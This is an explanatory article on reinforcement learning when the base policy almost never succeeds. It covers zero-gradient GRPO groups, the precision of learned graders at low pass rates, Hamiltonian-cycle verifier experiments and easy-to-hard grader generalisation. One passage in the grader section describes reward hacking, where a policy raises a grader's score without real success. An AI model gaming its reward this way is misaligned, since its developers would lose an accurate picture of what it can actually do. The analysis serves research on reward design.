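# Learning rewards for tasks the base policy almost never gets right

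## What rare success does to a grader and to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces now and then, so a task at which the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts provides very few successes to learn from.

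The same shortage makes scoring harder. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem against the known one, but many tasks have no such program, so developers train a second model to judge the attempts. The easiest training examples to collect are the first model's own attempts. If nearly all of those are failures, the judge is trained on almost no successes and then has to identify the rare success among many failures.

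The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers or actions, so two attempts at the same question may differ. The *base policy* is the policy before reinforcement learning begins. A task's *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one sampled attempt is correct, and *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

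The reward can come from an *exact checker* or a *learned grader*. An exact checker is a program that tests success directly, by matching answers or running a complete test suite. Training with one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A learned grader, also called a reward model, a verifier or a judge, is a model trained or prompted to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

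If a task has a pass rate of 0.1%, someone who labels a thousand attempts to train a grader can expect one success on average. The chance of getting none is 0.999^1000, or 37%, and the chance of getting exactly one is also 37%. The training set will therefore contain at most one success about three times in four. This is an extreme case of the class imbalance that also affects code judges. Collecting a hundred successes would require around 100,000 labels.

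### Why a group of failures gives no gradient

Most current work on language models uses policy gradients. For each attempt, the algorithm computes the change in the model's parameters that would make that attempt more likely. It multiplies this change by a weight, the *advantage*, and sums the results over all attempts. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

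Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, gets its weights by comparison. The algorithm samples a group of N attempts at the same task, scores them all, and measures each against the rest. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the advantage of attempt i as

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where r_i is the reward of attempt i and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take a group of 16 with one success, and let success earn 1 and failure 0. The mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success gets a weight of +3.87 and each failure a weight of −0.26. The update pulls hard towards the one good attempt and pushes gently away from the other fifteen.

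Now let all 16 fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the gradient is exactly zero. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, use a version of GRPO without the division and reach the same result. They add that neither larger batches of problems nor longer training helps while every attempt keeps failing. Punishing failure does not help either. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but sixteen rewards of −1 sit just as exactly on their own mean as sixteen zeros do. (A group that succeeds throughout also gives a zero gradient, which matters less, since the model can already do the task.)

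The *zero-reward barrier* is the state in which every sampled attempt fails, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. A group of N attempts provides a signal only if it contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, where p is the pass rate. At p = 0.1% and N = 16, this probability is 1.6%, or about one group in 63. Larger groups don't reduce the total sampling needed, because each success still takes about a thousand attempts on average. Zhang and colleagues sampled 128 problems per training step with eight attempts each. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.1%, a whole step would contain about one success. Their actual run shows roughly how reinforcement learning behaves when success is uncommon but not this rare. With an exact checker, training accuracy rose from 7.1% to 41.3% by step 50.

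A group with both successes and failures also provides less signal when its successes are few. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with binary rewards and no extra terms in the objective, the size of the GRPO gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of +1 and −1, the standard deviation peaks at 1 when half the group succeeds, and is 0.48 when one attempt in sixteen does.

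Some versions of GRPO also penalize divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model (the KL penalty). In those versions, a group of failures can still change the parameters, but the change has nothing to do with the task. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 competition problems from the MATH dataset, each of which a small mathematics model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, as expected from the formula, and the penalty dominated the updates.

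Groups whose attempts all get the same reward are common even on ordinary problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (59%) in one run on MATH with groups of eight. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late. That count includes both all-correct and all-wrong groups, so part of the rise may come from the model mastering easier problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) isolated the problems on which every attempt failed, and found that their share correlated with lower performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). This correlation proves little about cause, since a model that is weaker for any reason will fail every attempt on more problems.

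### The noise in a rare reward

When an attempt does succeed, it is a noisy guide to the direction in which the parameters should move. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds this noise. For any one direction in parameter space, each attempt contributes a quantity Z, its reward times the component of its gradient along that direction, and training relies on the average of Z. The signal-to-noise ratio is |E[Z]| / √E[Z²], where E is the expected value.

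A failure has reward 0 and so adds nothing to either expectation. Both therefore shrink in proportion to the pass rate:

E[Z] = p · E[Z | success]

E[Z²] = p · E[Z² | success]

The signal-to-noise ratio, |E[Z]| / √E[Z²], equals √p times the fraction |E[Z | success]| / √E[Z² | success]. The absolute value of an average never exceeds the root mean square, so this fraction is at most 1 and the signal-to-noise ratio is at most √p in any direction.

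At p = 0.1%, the ceiling on the ratio is 0.032. Averaging over N attempts multiplies the ratio by √N, so finding even the sign of one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/p attempts, here about a thousand, and more for high confidence. As with the labelled thousand, the most likely estimate from many fewer attempts is zero.

The bound applies only to the plain estimator, which multiplies gradients by rewards without comparing rewards within a group as GRPO does. It also assumes the policy stays fixed at its starting point, so it describes only the start of training, before any success has raised p. Finally, it assumes the reward is correct, so a thousand attempts is the number needed with an exact checker.

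### How rare "almost never" is

Researchers estimate a policy's pass rate p by sampling attempts and counting successes, and the count is often zero. A policy with pass rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3. So n failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only pass rates above about 3/n.

At commonly used sample sizes, seeing no successes does little to rule out higher pass rates. Zero successes in 64 attempts is compatible with a pass rate of nearly 5%, almost fifty times the 0.1% in the example. At that rate, more than half of all groups of 16 would contain a success, so zero reward would hardly be a barrier. Showing that a pass rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures.

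Qu and colleagues define a hard problem as one whose pass@k stays near zero for a sufficiently large k, and they test k up to 128. A problem with no success in 128 attempts can still have a pass rate of 2.3%. They also let attempts run to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), because a tight length limit makes easy problems look hard by cutting off answers that would have been correct. These choices affect how many problems count as hard. When they tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a training set of mathematics problems, the model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in 32 attempts each.

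More sampling changes such pictures a good deal. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 samples for each of 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and checked the answers with an exact checker. They computed pass@k from the n samples and the number c that were correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k samples contains no correct one. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 31% of the problems within 16 tries and 62% within 256. This means it solved more than two in five of the problems left unsolved after 16 tries when given up to 256.

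Selecting problems because a model solved them adds an upward bias to its measured success rate, on top of the noise. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid that lets the base model write but substitutes the reinforcement-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differ, at about 4% of positions. On eight problems that neither model had solved in 16 tries and that the hybrid had solved at least once, the hybrid was right in 12 of 128 attempts, or 9.4%. When the same hybrid was sampled 256 times per problem, its accuracy on those eight fell to 3.6%. The first figure partly reflected luck, because the problems had been chosen for the hybrid's success on them. Zhang and colleagues point this out and decline to treat the eight as proof that the hybrid reaches problems beyond the trained model.

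Conversely, problems chosen because a model failed on them turn out easier than they looked. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,023 MATH problems in five separate runs, with groups of eight and an exact checker. Using an earlier study's selection rule, they set aside 218 hard problems on which at least one run had recorded no reward. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once. They also measured how well a list of hard problems, here meaning those with a pass rate of at most 10%, reproduces when the model is sampled again. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either was only 0.63 to 0.73. They project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

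A respectable average pass rate can also hide many tasks with p near zero, on which groups keep failing. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

### What a grader's acceptance is worth

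Replacing the exact checker with a learned grader creates a different difficulty. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that the grader accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. How far a user can trust an acceptance depends on the *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, which neither rate measures.

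The formula follows from counting. Out of all attempts, a fraction p are correct, and the grader accepts a fraction TPR of those, which makes p·TPR. The remaining 1 − p are wrong, and the grader accepts a fraction FPR of those, which makes (1 − p)·FPR. Hence

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Suppose a grader with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% judges 100,000 attempts at the task with p = 0.1%. It accepts 90 of the 100 correct attempts and 1,998 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only 90 of its 2,088 acceptances are right, a precision of about 4%.

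A better eye for correct answers would barely help: with a true positive rate of 100%, precision rises only to 4.8%. What matters is the false positive rate. Precision reaches 50% when the two terms in the denominator are equal, that is, when FPR = p·TPR / (1 − p). In the example this is 0.09%, or one wrong acceptance in about 1,100 failures. For a precision of 90% the rate has to fall to 0.01%. The same grader is perfectly serviceable on easier tasks:

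| Pass rate | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures | Precision at 90% TPR and 2% FPR | FPR that gives 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 83% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.4% | 0.009% |

Overall accuracy hides these effects. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), who work on predicting events such as cardiac arrest in hospital, point out in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* that a classifier that always predicts the common outcome has an accuracy of 1 − p. On the example task, a grader that rejects everything is therefore 99.9% accurate, while the grader that accepts 90% of successes and 2% of failures is only 98% accurate.

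Measured results match the formula. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that flag invented references in scientific papers, at a realistic base rate of about 2% invented entries. The most aggressive tools caught at least 87% of the invented references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags (2.9%) was correct, hardly better than the 2% or so expected from flagging entries at random.

Adding a second grader helps less than it would if graders made their mistakes independently. If they did, and both had the same error rates, accepting only the answers that both accept would cut the false positive rate to 0.04% and raise precision in the example to 67%. But real graders often make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, so a second grader would usually accept those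 answers too.

Exact checkers also make errors, though mostly by rejecting correct answers, which does little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that rule-based answer checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics but accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, often because of differences in notation or formatting. Rejecting a tenth of the successes only lowers a pass rate of 0.1% to an effective 0.09%. The precision figure is less reassuring, because precision depends on the pass rate in the test that measured it. If half the attempts in a test were correct, a checker with a precision of 0.99 and a true positive rate of 90% would have a false positive rate of about 0.9%. On the task with p = 0.1%, that checker would have a precision of 9%. Many answer checkers probably do far better, and one in the review accepted no wrong answers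 on MATH-500. But another accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger, and a policy that rarely succeeds has many chances to produce a wrong answer that such a checker accepts.

A developer can measure a grader's false positive rate without finding any successes, because failures are plentiful. By the 3/n rule, if the grader accepted none of some 3,300 known failures, that would show that the rate is below 0.09%. The true positive rate is harder to measure because it requires correct attempts, and the base policy produces only one per thousand.

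The grader's errors also give more GRPO groups a nonzero gradient. With the 90% and 2% rates, about 29% of groups of 16 contain at least one accepted attempt, though only 1.6% contain a real success. In about nineteen out of twenty groups with an accepted attempt, every accepted attempt is wrong. An imperfect grader therefore gets training past the zero-reward barrier mainly by rewarding failures, and the damage can grow as training makes those failures more common. When the grader's score rises without a matching rise in real success, the result is called *reward hacking*.

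### Finding a success and recognising it

More sampling raises the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but it doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that if a user keeps sampling until the grader accepts an answer, the share of correct answers among those accepted converges to the grader's precision. Iyengar derives the corresponding formula for a fixed number of attempts. In a thousand attempts at the task with p = 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one is correct, but an answer chosen at random from those the grader accepts is correct 4.3% of the time. With ten thousand attempts, at least one would almost certainly be correct, but the 4.3% would stay the same.

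Iyengar writes the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the selection procedure picks it, given that it exists. The two factors can differ widely on real tasks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the samples include a correct answer for 98% of problems, but choosing the most common answer gets only about 43% right.

Training on rare successes raises the same two questions. The first is whether anyone can find a success at all, either by sampling enough attempts from the policy or by *seeding*, which means supplying full or partial successes that the policy did not find itself. The second is whether the grader can recognise a success among the failures. An experiment in which an exact checker supplies the reward can answer the first question but doesn't test the second, because the checker already identifies the successes.

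## Hamiltonian cycles: a grader that checks what its model never writes

A grader can learn to recognise successes that its own model never produces if someone supplies examples. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on Hamiltonian cycles in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route through ten vertices means looking up ten edges. Finding one is much harder. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method does it efficiently in all large graphs.

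The researchers started from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and trained graders on 1,000 examples. Each example listed the edges of a ten-vertex graph and gave two orderings of the vertices, one that forms a Hamiltonian cycle and one that does not. The grader learned to score the valid ordering higher. On 200 new graphs, one type of grader ranked the two orderings correctly 98.0% of the time and another type 99.3%. The second type can still write text, so the researchers also asked it to write one cycle for each of the 1,200 graphs, and none of its answers was correct. These figures are averages over three training runs, and graphs with 8 or 12 vertices gave similar results. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, so it tests only recognition.

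Razin and colleagues made each graph by picking a random ordering, adding the ten edges that join it into a cycle, and then adding each of the other 35 edges with probability 20%. Such a graph has about 11 Hamiltonian cycles on average, out of 181,440 possible, so a random ordering succeeds about once in 16,000 tries. 1,200 random orderings would most likely contain no success either. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 1,200 tries puts the pass rate below about 0.25%, but it doesn't show how far below.

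The ranking accuracy can also mislead, because each test pair contains one success and one failure. Among 16,000 random orderings with one success, a grader that ranks 98.0% of pairs correctly would place about 320 wrong orderings above the right one, and a grader at 99.3% would place about 110 above it. The wrong orderings in the test may also have been easy to spot. The researchers don't say how they chose them, but in a random ordering about six of the ten steps use an edge that doesn't exist. An ordering with only one missing edge would be a harder test.

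### Two ways to get a reward from a language model

The two types of grader start from the same network and train on the same data. An *explicit reward model* adds a scoring head. The network turns the prompt x and the answer y into a vector of numbers, the hidden representation h, and the head multiplies it by a learned vector u:

r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩

An *implicit reward model* has no head. Its reward comes from the probability that the network assigns to the answer:

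r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π is the model after training, π_ref is a fixed reference (usually the same model before training), and β is a positive constant (0.01 in this experiment). An answer gets a high reward if training has made it more probable.

Both types minimise the loss −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the correct answer, y⁻ is the wrong one, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer's reward rises relative to the wrong one's. Training an implicit model this way is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and developers normally use it to improve a policy rather than to build a grader.

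Implicit models often rank answers less accurately than explicit ones. One suggested reason was that their task is harder. Raising an answer's reward means raising its probability, so an implicit model seems to need to learn to write correct answers to recognise them. The Hamiltonian cycle results count against this explanation, since the implicit model ranked answers slightly better than the explicit one but wrote no cycles.

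### Why ranking an answer first does not mean writing it

Theorem 1 of the same paper explains how this is possible. Call a grader a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer to a prompt at least δ above every wrong one. The proof builds an implicit model with this property:

1. Multiply the reference probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/β), and leave the wrong answers alone.
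2. The probabilities now add up to more than 1, so divide them all by their sum, Z. If P is the total reference probability of the correct answers, then Z = 1 + P(e^(δ/β) − 1).
3. Put the results into the reward formula. Every correct answer gets δ − β ln Z and every wrong answer gets −β ln Z, so the gap is exactly δ.
4. Since Z is greater than 1, the total probability of a correct answer is at most P · e^(δ/β).

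Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, with a reference probability of 10⁻¹², and the construction raises it to 10⁻¹¹. The factor is 10, so δ/β = ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and with β = 0.01 the correct answer's reward is about 0.023. Each wrong answer loses about nine parts in a trillion of its probability, so its reward is slightly below zero. The correct answer therefore outranks every wrong one, including those the model writes all the time, but the model would still need a hundred billion samples on average to produce it once. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so it can be high while both are tiny.

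The researchers extend this to prompts of growing length. They call a model an efficient generator if its probability of a correct answer shrinks no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in the prompt's length. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, an implicit model can be a perfect verifier without becoming an efficient generator, because multiplying a probability by a constant cannot turn faster-than-polynomial decay into polynomial decay.

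However, the constant can be large. With β = 0.01, a margin of 0.276 corresponds to a factor of about 10¹², and the same construction would then write the correct answer half the time. The result stands because ranking needs only a small positive margin, but an implicit grader with a large margin might also generate correct answers often. The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Its construction uses the set of correct answers, which a real training run doesn't have. The evidence that ordinary training can produce such a model comes from the experiment.

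### Why implicit models generalise worse

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit models to their reliance on particular tokens. They calculate how one training step on a correct answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻ changes the reward of a new answer, assuming the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to ⟨h_new, h⁺ − h⁻⟩, so the new answer's reward rises if its representation is more like that of y⁺ than that of y⁻, whatever words it uses. The change for an implicit model also depends on whether the answers share tokens, so the reward can fall for a new answer that means the same as y⁺ but uses different words.

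In a simplified setting with one-token answers, they prove that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it never saw in training, however long it trains. It can do worse in practice. They trained models to prefer a few stock phrases of agreement over stock phrases of disagreement, then reworded the phrases. Explicit models ranked every reworded pair correctly. Implicit models ranked about 2% correctly, nearly always preferring the disagreement.

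Larger tests on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave a more mixed picture:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
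| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better than implicit models on new wording, but implicit models did as well or better on new subjects. The implicit models' weakness on new wording probably doesn't show up with Hamiltonian cycles, because every answer uses the same ten vertex labels. That weakness would matter for a grader that trains on supplied solutions, such as textbook proofs, and then judges a policy that writes in another style.

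### What failures alone can teach

The researchers got 1,000 correct orderings without solving anything, because they chose each cycle first and drew the graph around it. Collecting as many by random guessing would have taken about 16 million attempts. The experiment therefore shows that a grader can recognise correct orderings without generating them, but it doesn't show that a grader can learn to recognise success from a policy's failures.

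Failures alone cannot teach a grader to accept correct answers. The pairwise loss can't be computed, because each pair needs a correct answer. Training with yes-or-no labels is possible, but a grader that rejects everything fits a set of failures just as well as a perfect grader does, and adding more failures doesn't help distinguish the two. If a grader trained only on failures does accept a correct answer, that ability must come from something else, such as pretraining or transfer from easier problems whose successes were available. Failures can still lower the false positive rate by ruling out graders that accept too much.

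More detailed labels partly get around the limit. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies graders that read a step-by-step solution and point to the first faulty step. The training data mark that step in every failed solution, so an attempt that fails at step seven also supplies six steps marked as correct. On Hamiltonian cycles, such labels could teach a grader that each step must follow an edge and must not revisit a vertex. The grader could then apply these rules to a complete cycle, even if it had never seen one. The labels help less if every attempt fails at the same hard step, because then no example shows that step done correctly.

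### How many labelled attempts are enough

When the training data do include successes, the number of examples needed can be modest. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate graders, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training data. Balcan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − q, its error rate on new attempts is at most ε if the number of labelled attempts is at least

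m = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/q))

The formula holds because a candidate with an error rate above ε gets all m training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that at least one such candidate in H does so is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is at most q when m satisfies the formula. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, about 1,700 labelled attempts are enough. For infinite sets, a multiple of d · log T replaces ln |H|, where T is the maximum number of steps and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way.

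An error rate of 1% is too high to be useful at a pass rate of 0.1%, because a grader can reject every success and still be 99.9% accurate. To guarantee that the grader accepts at least half of the successes, ε has to be 0.05%, which takes about 34,000 labelled attempts, including about 34 successes. The grader's precision would then be at least two-thirds, compared with 4% in the earlier example, but only on attempts like those in the training data.

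The proof needs that restriction because it assumes that new attempts come from the same distribution as the training data. Balcan and colleagues point out that using the grader can break this assumption. When the grader flags a step as faulty, the model will try a different one, and the revised solution no longer comes from the original distribution. Reinforcement learning also changes the distribution, since it moves the policy towards whatever the grader accepts.

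They also analyse a stronger goal: for most problems, the grader must reject every faulty solution, wherever it comes from. Someone must again supply correct solutions. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the formula above still holds, with m now counting problems. The learner makes its own faulty solutions by changing one step of a correct one. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, it may need a number of examples proportional to |H|, which for a million candidates means hundreds of thousands or more. Some structured sets need far fewer. For example, if a solution is valid exactly when it uses only allowed steps, and the learner must find out which of n possible steps are allowed, a number of examples proportional to n is enough, although there are 2^n candidates.

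A follow-up paper, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), drops the fixed distribution. It lets attempts arrive in any order, even an adversarial one, and has an expert correct the grader after each attempt. A grader that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A grader that must never accept an error may wrongly reject correct work 999,999 times. Allowing it a single false acceptance lowers the worst case to about 1,400 mistakes.

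They also prove that a grader may need to train on the consequences of its own mistakes. If the training data contain only the policy's interactions with a perfect grader, they don't show what the policy does after a wrong rejection, and the learned grader may accept errors there. In their example, such a grader must either reject a sizeable share of correct work or accept errors at a rate of at least about d/m, where m is the number of training examples. Training on the grader's own interactions lowers the false acceptance rate to about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors.

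A good enough step grader can make up for a policy that almost never succeeds. If the policy gets each step right 10% of the time, it completes a ten-step solution once in ten billion attempts. With a perfect grader checking each step, it can retry until a step passes and finish after about a hundred proposals. As Balcan and colleagues note, the grader must check whether a step makes progress as well as whether it is valid. For Hamiltonian cycles, checking that the next edge exists is trivial, but checking progress is hard because no known method can efficiently determine, in every large graph, whether a partial route can still become a full cycle.

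## Graders trained on easy mathematics and used on hard mathematics

A policy that almost never solves hard problems may still solve easier ones of the same kind often enough to provide examples of success for training a grader. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a grader trained on such examples still works on the hard problems. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and trained the graders only on solutions to the easy problems. An exact checker scored the final results on MATH-500.

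The policies were two versions of Llemma, a mathematics model, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. Both are weak by current standards, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the scores. The researchers first fine-tuned them to imitate worked solutions to easy problems, using either PRM800K, which contains solutions by GPT-4, or MetaMath, which was written by ChatGPT. With one attempt per problem, the 7B model solved 12.2% of the hard test problems after training on PRM800K and 14.9% after training on MetaMath.

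These rates are low but not near zero. If every hard problem had a pass rate of 12.2%, about 87% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures, so the zero-reward barrier would rarely matter. Many level 5 problems stayed unsolved even after many samples, but problems with no correct attempts can't be used to test whether a grader recognises success.

### Outcome and process reward models

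An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a whole solution ends in the right answer. To train one, Sun and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each easy question, labelled them by their final answers, and kept the ratio of correct to wrong solutions for each question between 1:3 and 3:1. Easy questions yield enough correct and wrong solutions to do this. On a task with a pass rate of 0.1%, 32 samples would contain no correct solution 97% of the time.

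A *process reward model* judges each step of a solution separately. Its labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, or from sampling, where a model continues the solution from a given step and the step is rated by whether the continuations reach the right answer. For MetaMath, the researchers used the sampled labels in Math-Shepherd. Sampled labels run into the same shortage on hard problems, because if almost every continuation fails, a good step looks as bad as a faulty one.

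A process model gives each step of a solution a probability of being correct. Sun and colleagues combined these probabilities into one score by taking either their product or their minimum. If a solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, the product is 0.60 and the minimum is 0.95. If one step drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.06 and the minimum to 0.1, so a single bad step greatly lowers the score under either method.

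A combined model, trained on both kinds of data, was also tested on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions by the 7B policy. It judged 74.4% correctly, against 71.7% for the outcome model and 63.5% for the process model. That accuracy is too low to rely on a single verdict. If the combined model is equally accurate on right and wrong solutions, only 29% of the solutions it accepts are correct when the policy's pass rate is 12.2%, and only 0.3% when the pass rate is 0.1%.

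An outcome model trained on easy answers can be useful on hard problems, apparently because it learns to recognise sound steps, and hard problems reuse many of the steps found in easy ones. If it instead judged solutions by working out the answer itself, it would fail wherever it couldn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues found that its judgments agreed more with the process model's than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The results by subject also fit this explanation. The combined model carried over best to algebra and precalculus, where a harder problem often means a longer chain of familiar manipulations, and worst to counting and probability.

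### Choosing among many answers

The researchers used the graders in two ways. In *reranking*, the grader helps choose among a fixed policy's answers, while in reinforcement learning, its scores change the policy. The evidence is much stronger for reranking.

The best reranking method was *weighted voting*. In an ordinary majority vote, every sampled solution counts as one vote for its final answer. In weighted voting, each solution counts as much as its grader score, so the total for an answer a is

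score(a) = sum of r_i over all solutions i that end in a

where r_i is the score of solution i. In one level 5 problem, a robot travels a kilometre in 2.5 hours, and the question is how long a hallway is if the robot takes 90 seconds to travel down it. The answer is 10 metres. A majority vote would have chosen 36, with 139 votes against 99. The grader gave the solutions ending in 36 a total of 11.3 and those ending in 10 a total of 23.7, so weighted voting chose correctly. The average score was 0.08 for a wrong solution and 0.24 for a right one, and this modest difference was enough because there were so many votes.

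Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones. A 34B model with reranking solved 52.5% of MATH-500 with 1,024 samples per problem. Majority voting with an easy-trained 34B model reached at most 46.0%, with 256 samples. A 7B grader also improved the 34B model's answers, so the grader didn't have to be as large as the policy.

The alternative, *best-of-n*, picks the single solution with the highest score. It did worse than weighted voting and about as well as a majority vote. Sun and colleagues suggest that the grader may have been too weak for it. Among many wrong solutions, some will happen to get a very high score, and best-of-n picks those.

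This difference matters when success is rare. In the robot problem, a single correct solution could have added at most 1 to its answer's total, while the wrong answer's total was 11.3. Weighted voting worked best in this experiment, but it requires the correct answer to turn up repeatedly, so a very low pass rate rules it out. Best-of-n can pick out a single correct solution, but only if the grader scores it above every incorrect one.

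### Training the policy on hard questions

Sun and colleagues used only the 7B model for reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method like GRPO, but it compares each attempt with a second network's prediction instead of with other attempts in a group. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several solutions to each question, the researchers pair high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones for DPO training, and the cycle repeats with new solutions.

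Some runs used only easy questions, with an exact checker for the final answers. Others added hard questions scored only by the easy-trained process model. For comparison, there were also runs in which the exact checker scored the hard questions too. The reported percentages imply that the test contained 262 hard problems and 238 easy ones, which gives these counts:

| Starting data | Method | Reward on hard questions | Hard problems solved (of 262) | Easy problems solved (of 238) |
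|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | No reinforcement learning | – | 32 | 67 |
| PRM800K | PPO | No hard questions | 37 | 100 |
| PRM800K | PPO | Easy-trained grader | 39 | 108 |
| PRM800K | PPO | Exact checker | 28 | 100 |
| MetaMath | No reinforcement learning | – | 39 | 105 |
| MetaMath | PPO | No hard questions | 40 | 121 |
| MetaMath | PPO | Easy-trained grader | 42 | 128 |
| MetaMath | PPO | Exact checker | 35 | 121 |
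| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | No hard questions | 42 | 128 |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | Easy-trained grader | 28 | 118 |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO | Exact checker and grader | 32 | 114 |

With PPO, adding hard questions scored by the grader raised accuracy on hard problems from 14.1% to 14.9% in one setup and from 15.3% to 16.0% in the other, a gain of two problems each time. When a model solves about 40 of 262 problems, chance alone moves the count by around six, so both gains are well within chance variation. The runs also changed two things at once, adding the hard questions and starting to use the process model on the easy ones. Most of the improvement was on easy problems, where the models solved eight more in one setup and seven more in the other.

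With iterative DPO, hard accuracy fell from 16.0% to 10.7%, a loss of 14 problems, and the model also solved ten fewer easy ones. This comparison is cleaner because both runs used the process model, so only the questions changed. However, the stated rule for building pairs requires the two scores to differ by more than 1, which is impossible for hard questions. An easy solution gets between 0 and 1 from the grader, plus 1 if the answer is right, but a hard solution gets only the grader's score. The researchers presumably used a looser rule for hard questions, which may have let in poor pairs.

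The grader can't fully explain the loss, because hard questions also lowered the count when the exact checker scored them. It fell from 37 to 28 and from 40 to 35 with PPO, and from 42 to 32 with DPO. Noise may be part of the reason, since successes on hard questions are uncommon and some probably reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the exact checker still rewards.

The best evidence for the easy-trained grader comes from comparing PPO runs that used all the questions. Runs with the grader solved 39 hard problems, compared with 28 for runs with exact answers. In the other setup, the totals were 42 and 35. A process model can give a higher score to a wrong solution with mostly sound steps, while an exact checker gives every wrong solution zero. But no PPO run used the process model with only easy questions, so the advantage may have come from better feedback on the easy questions.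 Iterative DPO did use the process model with only easy questions, and it solved 170 of the 500 test problems (34.0%). PPO with all the questions solved the same number, which Sun and colleagues present as their best reinforcement learning result.

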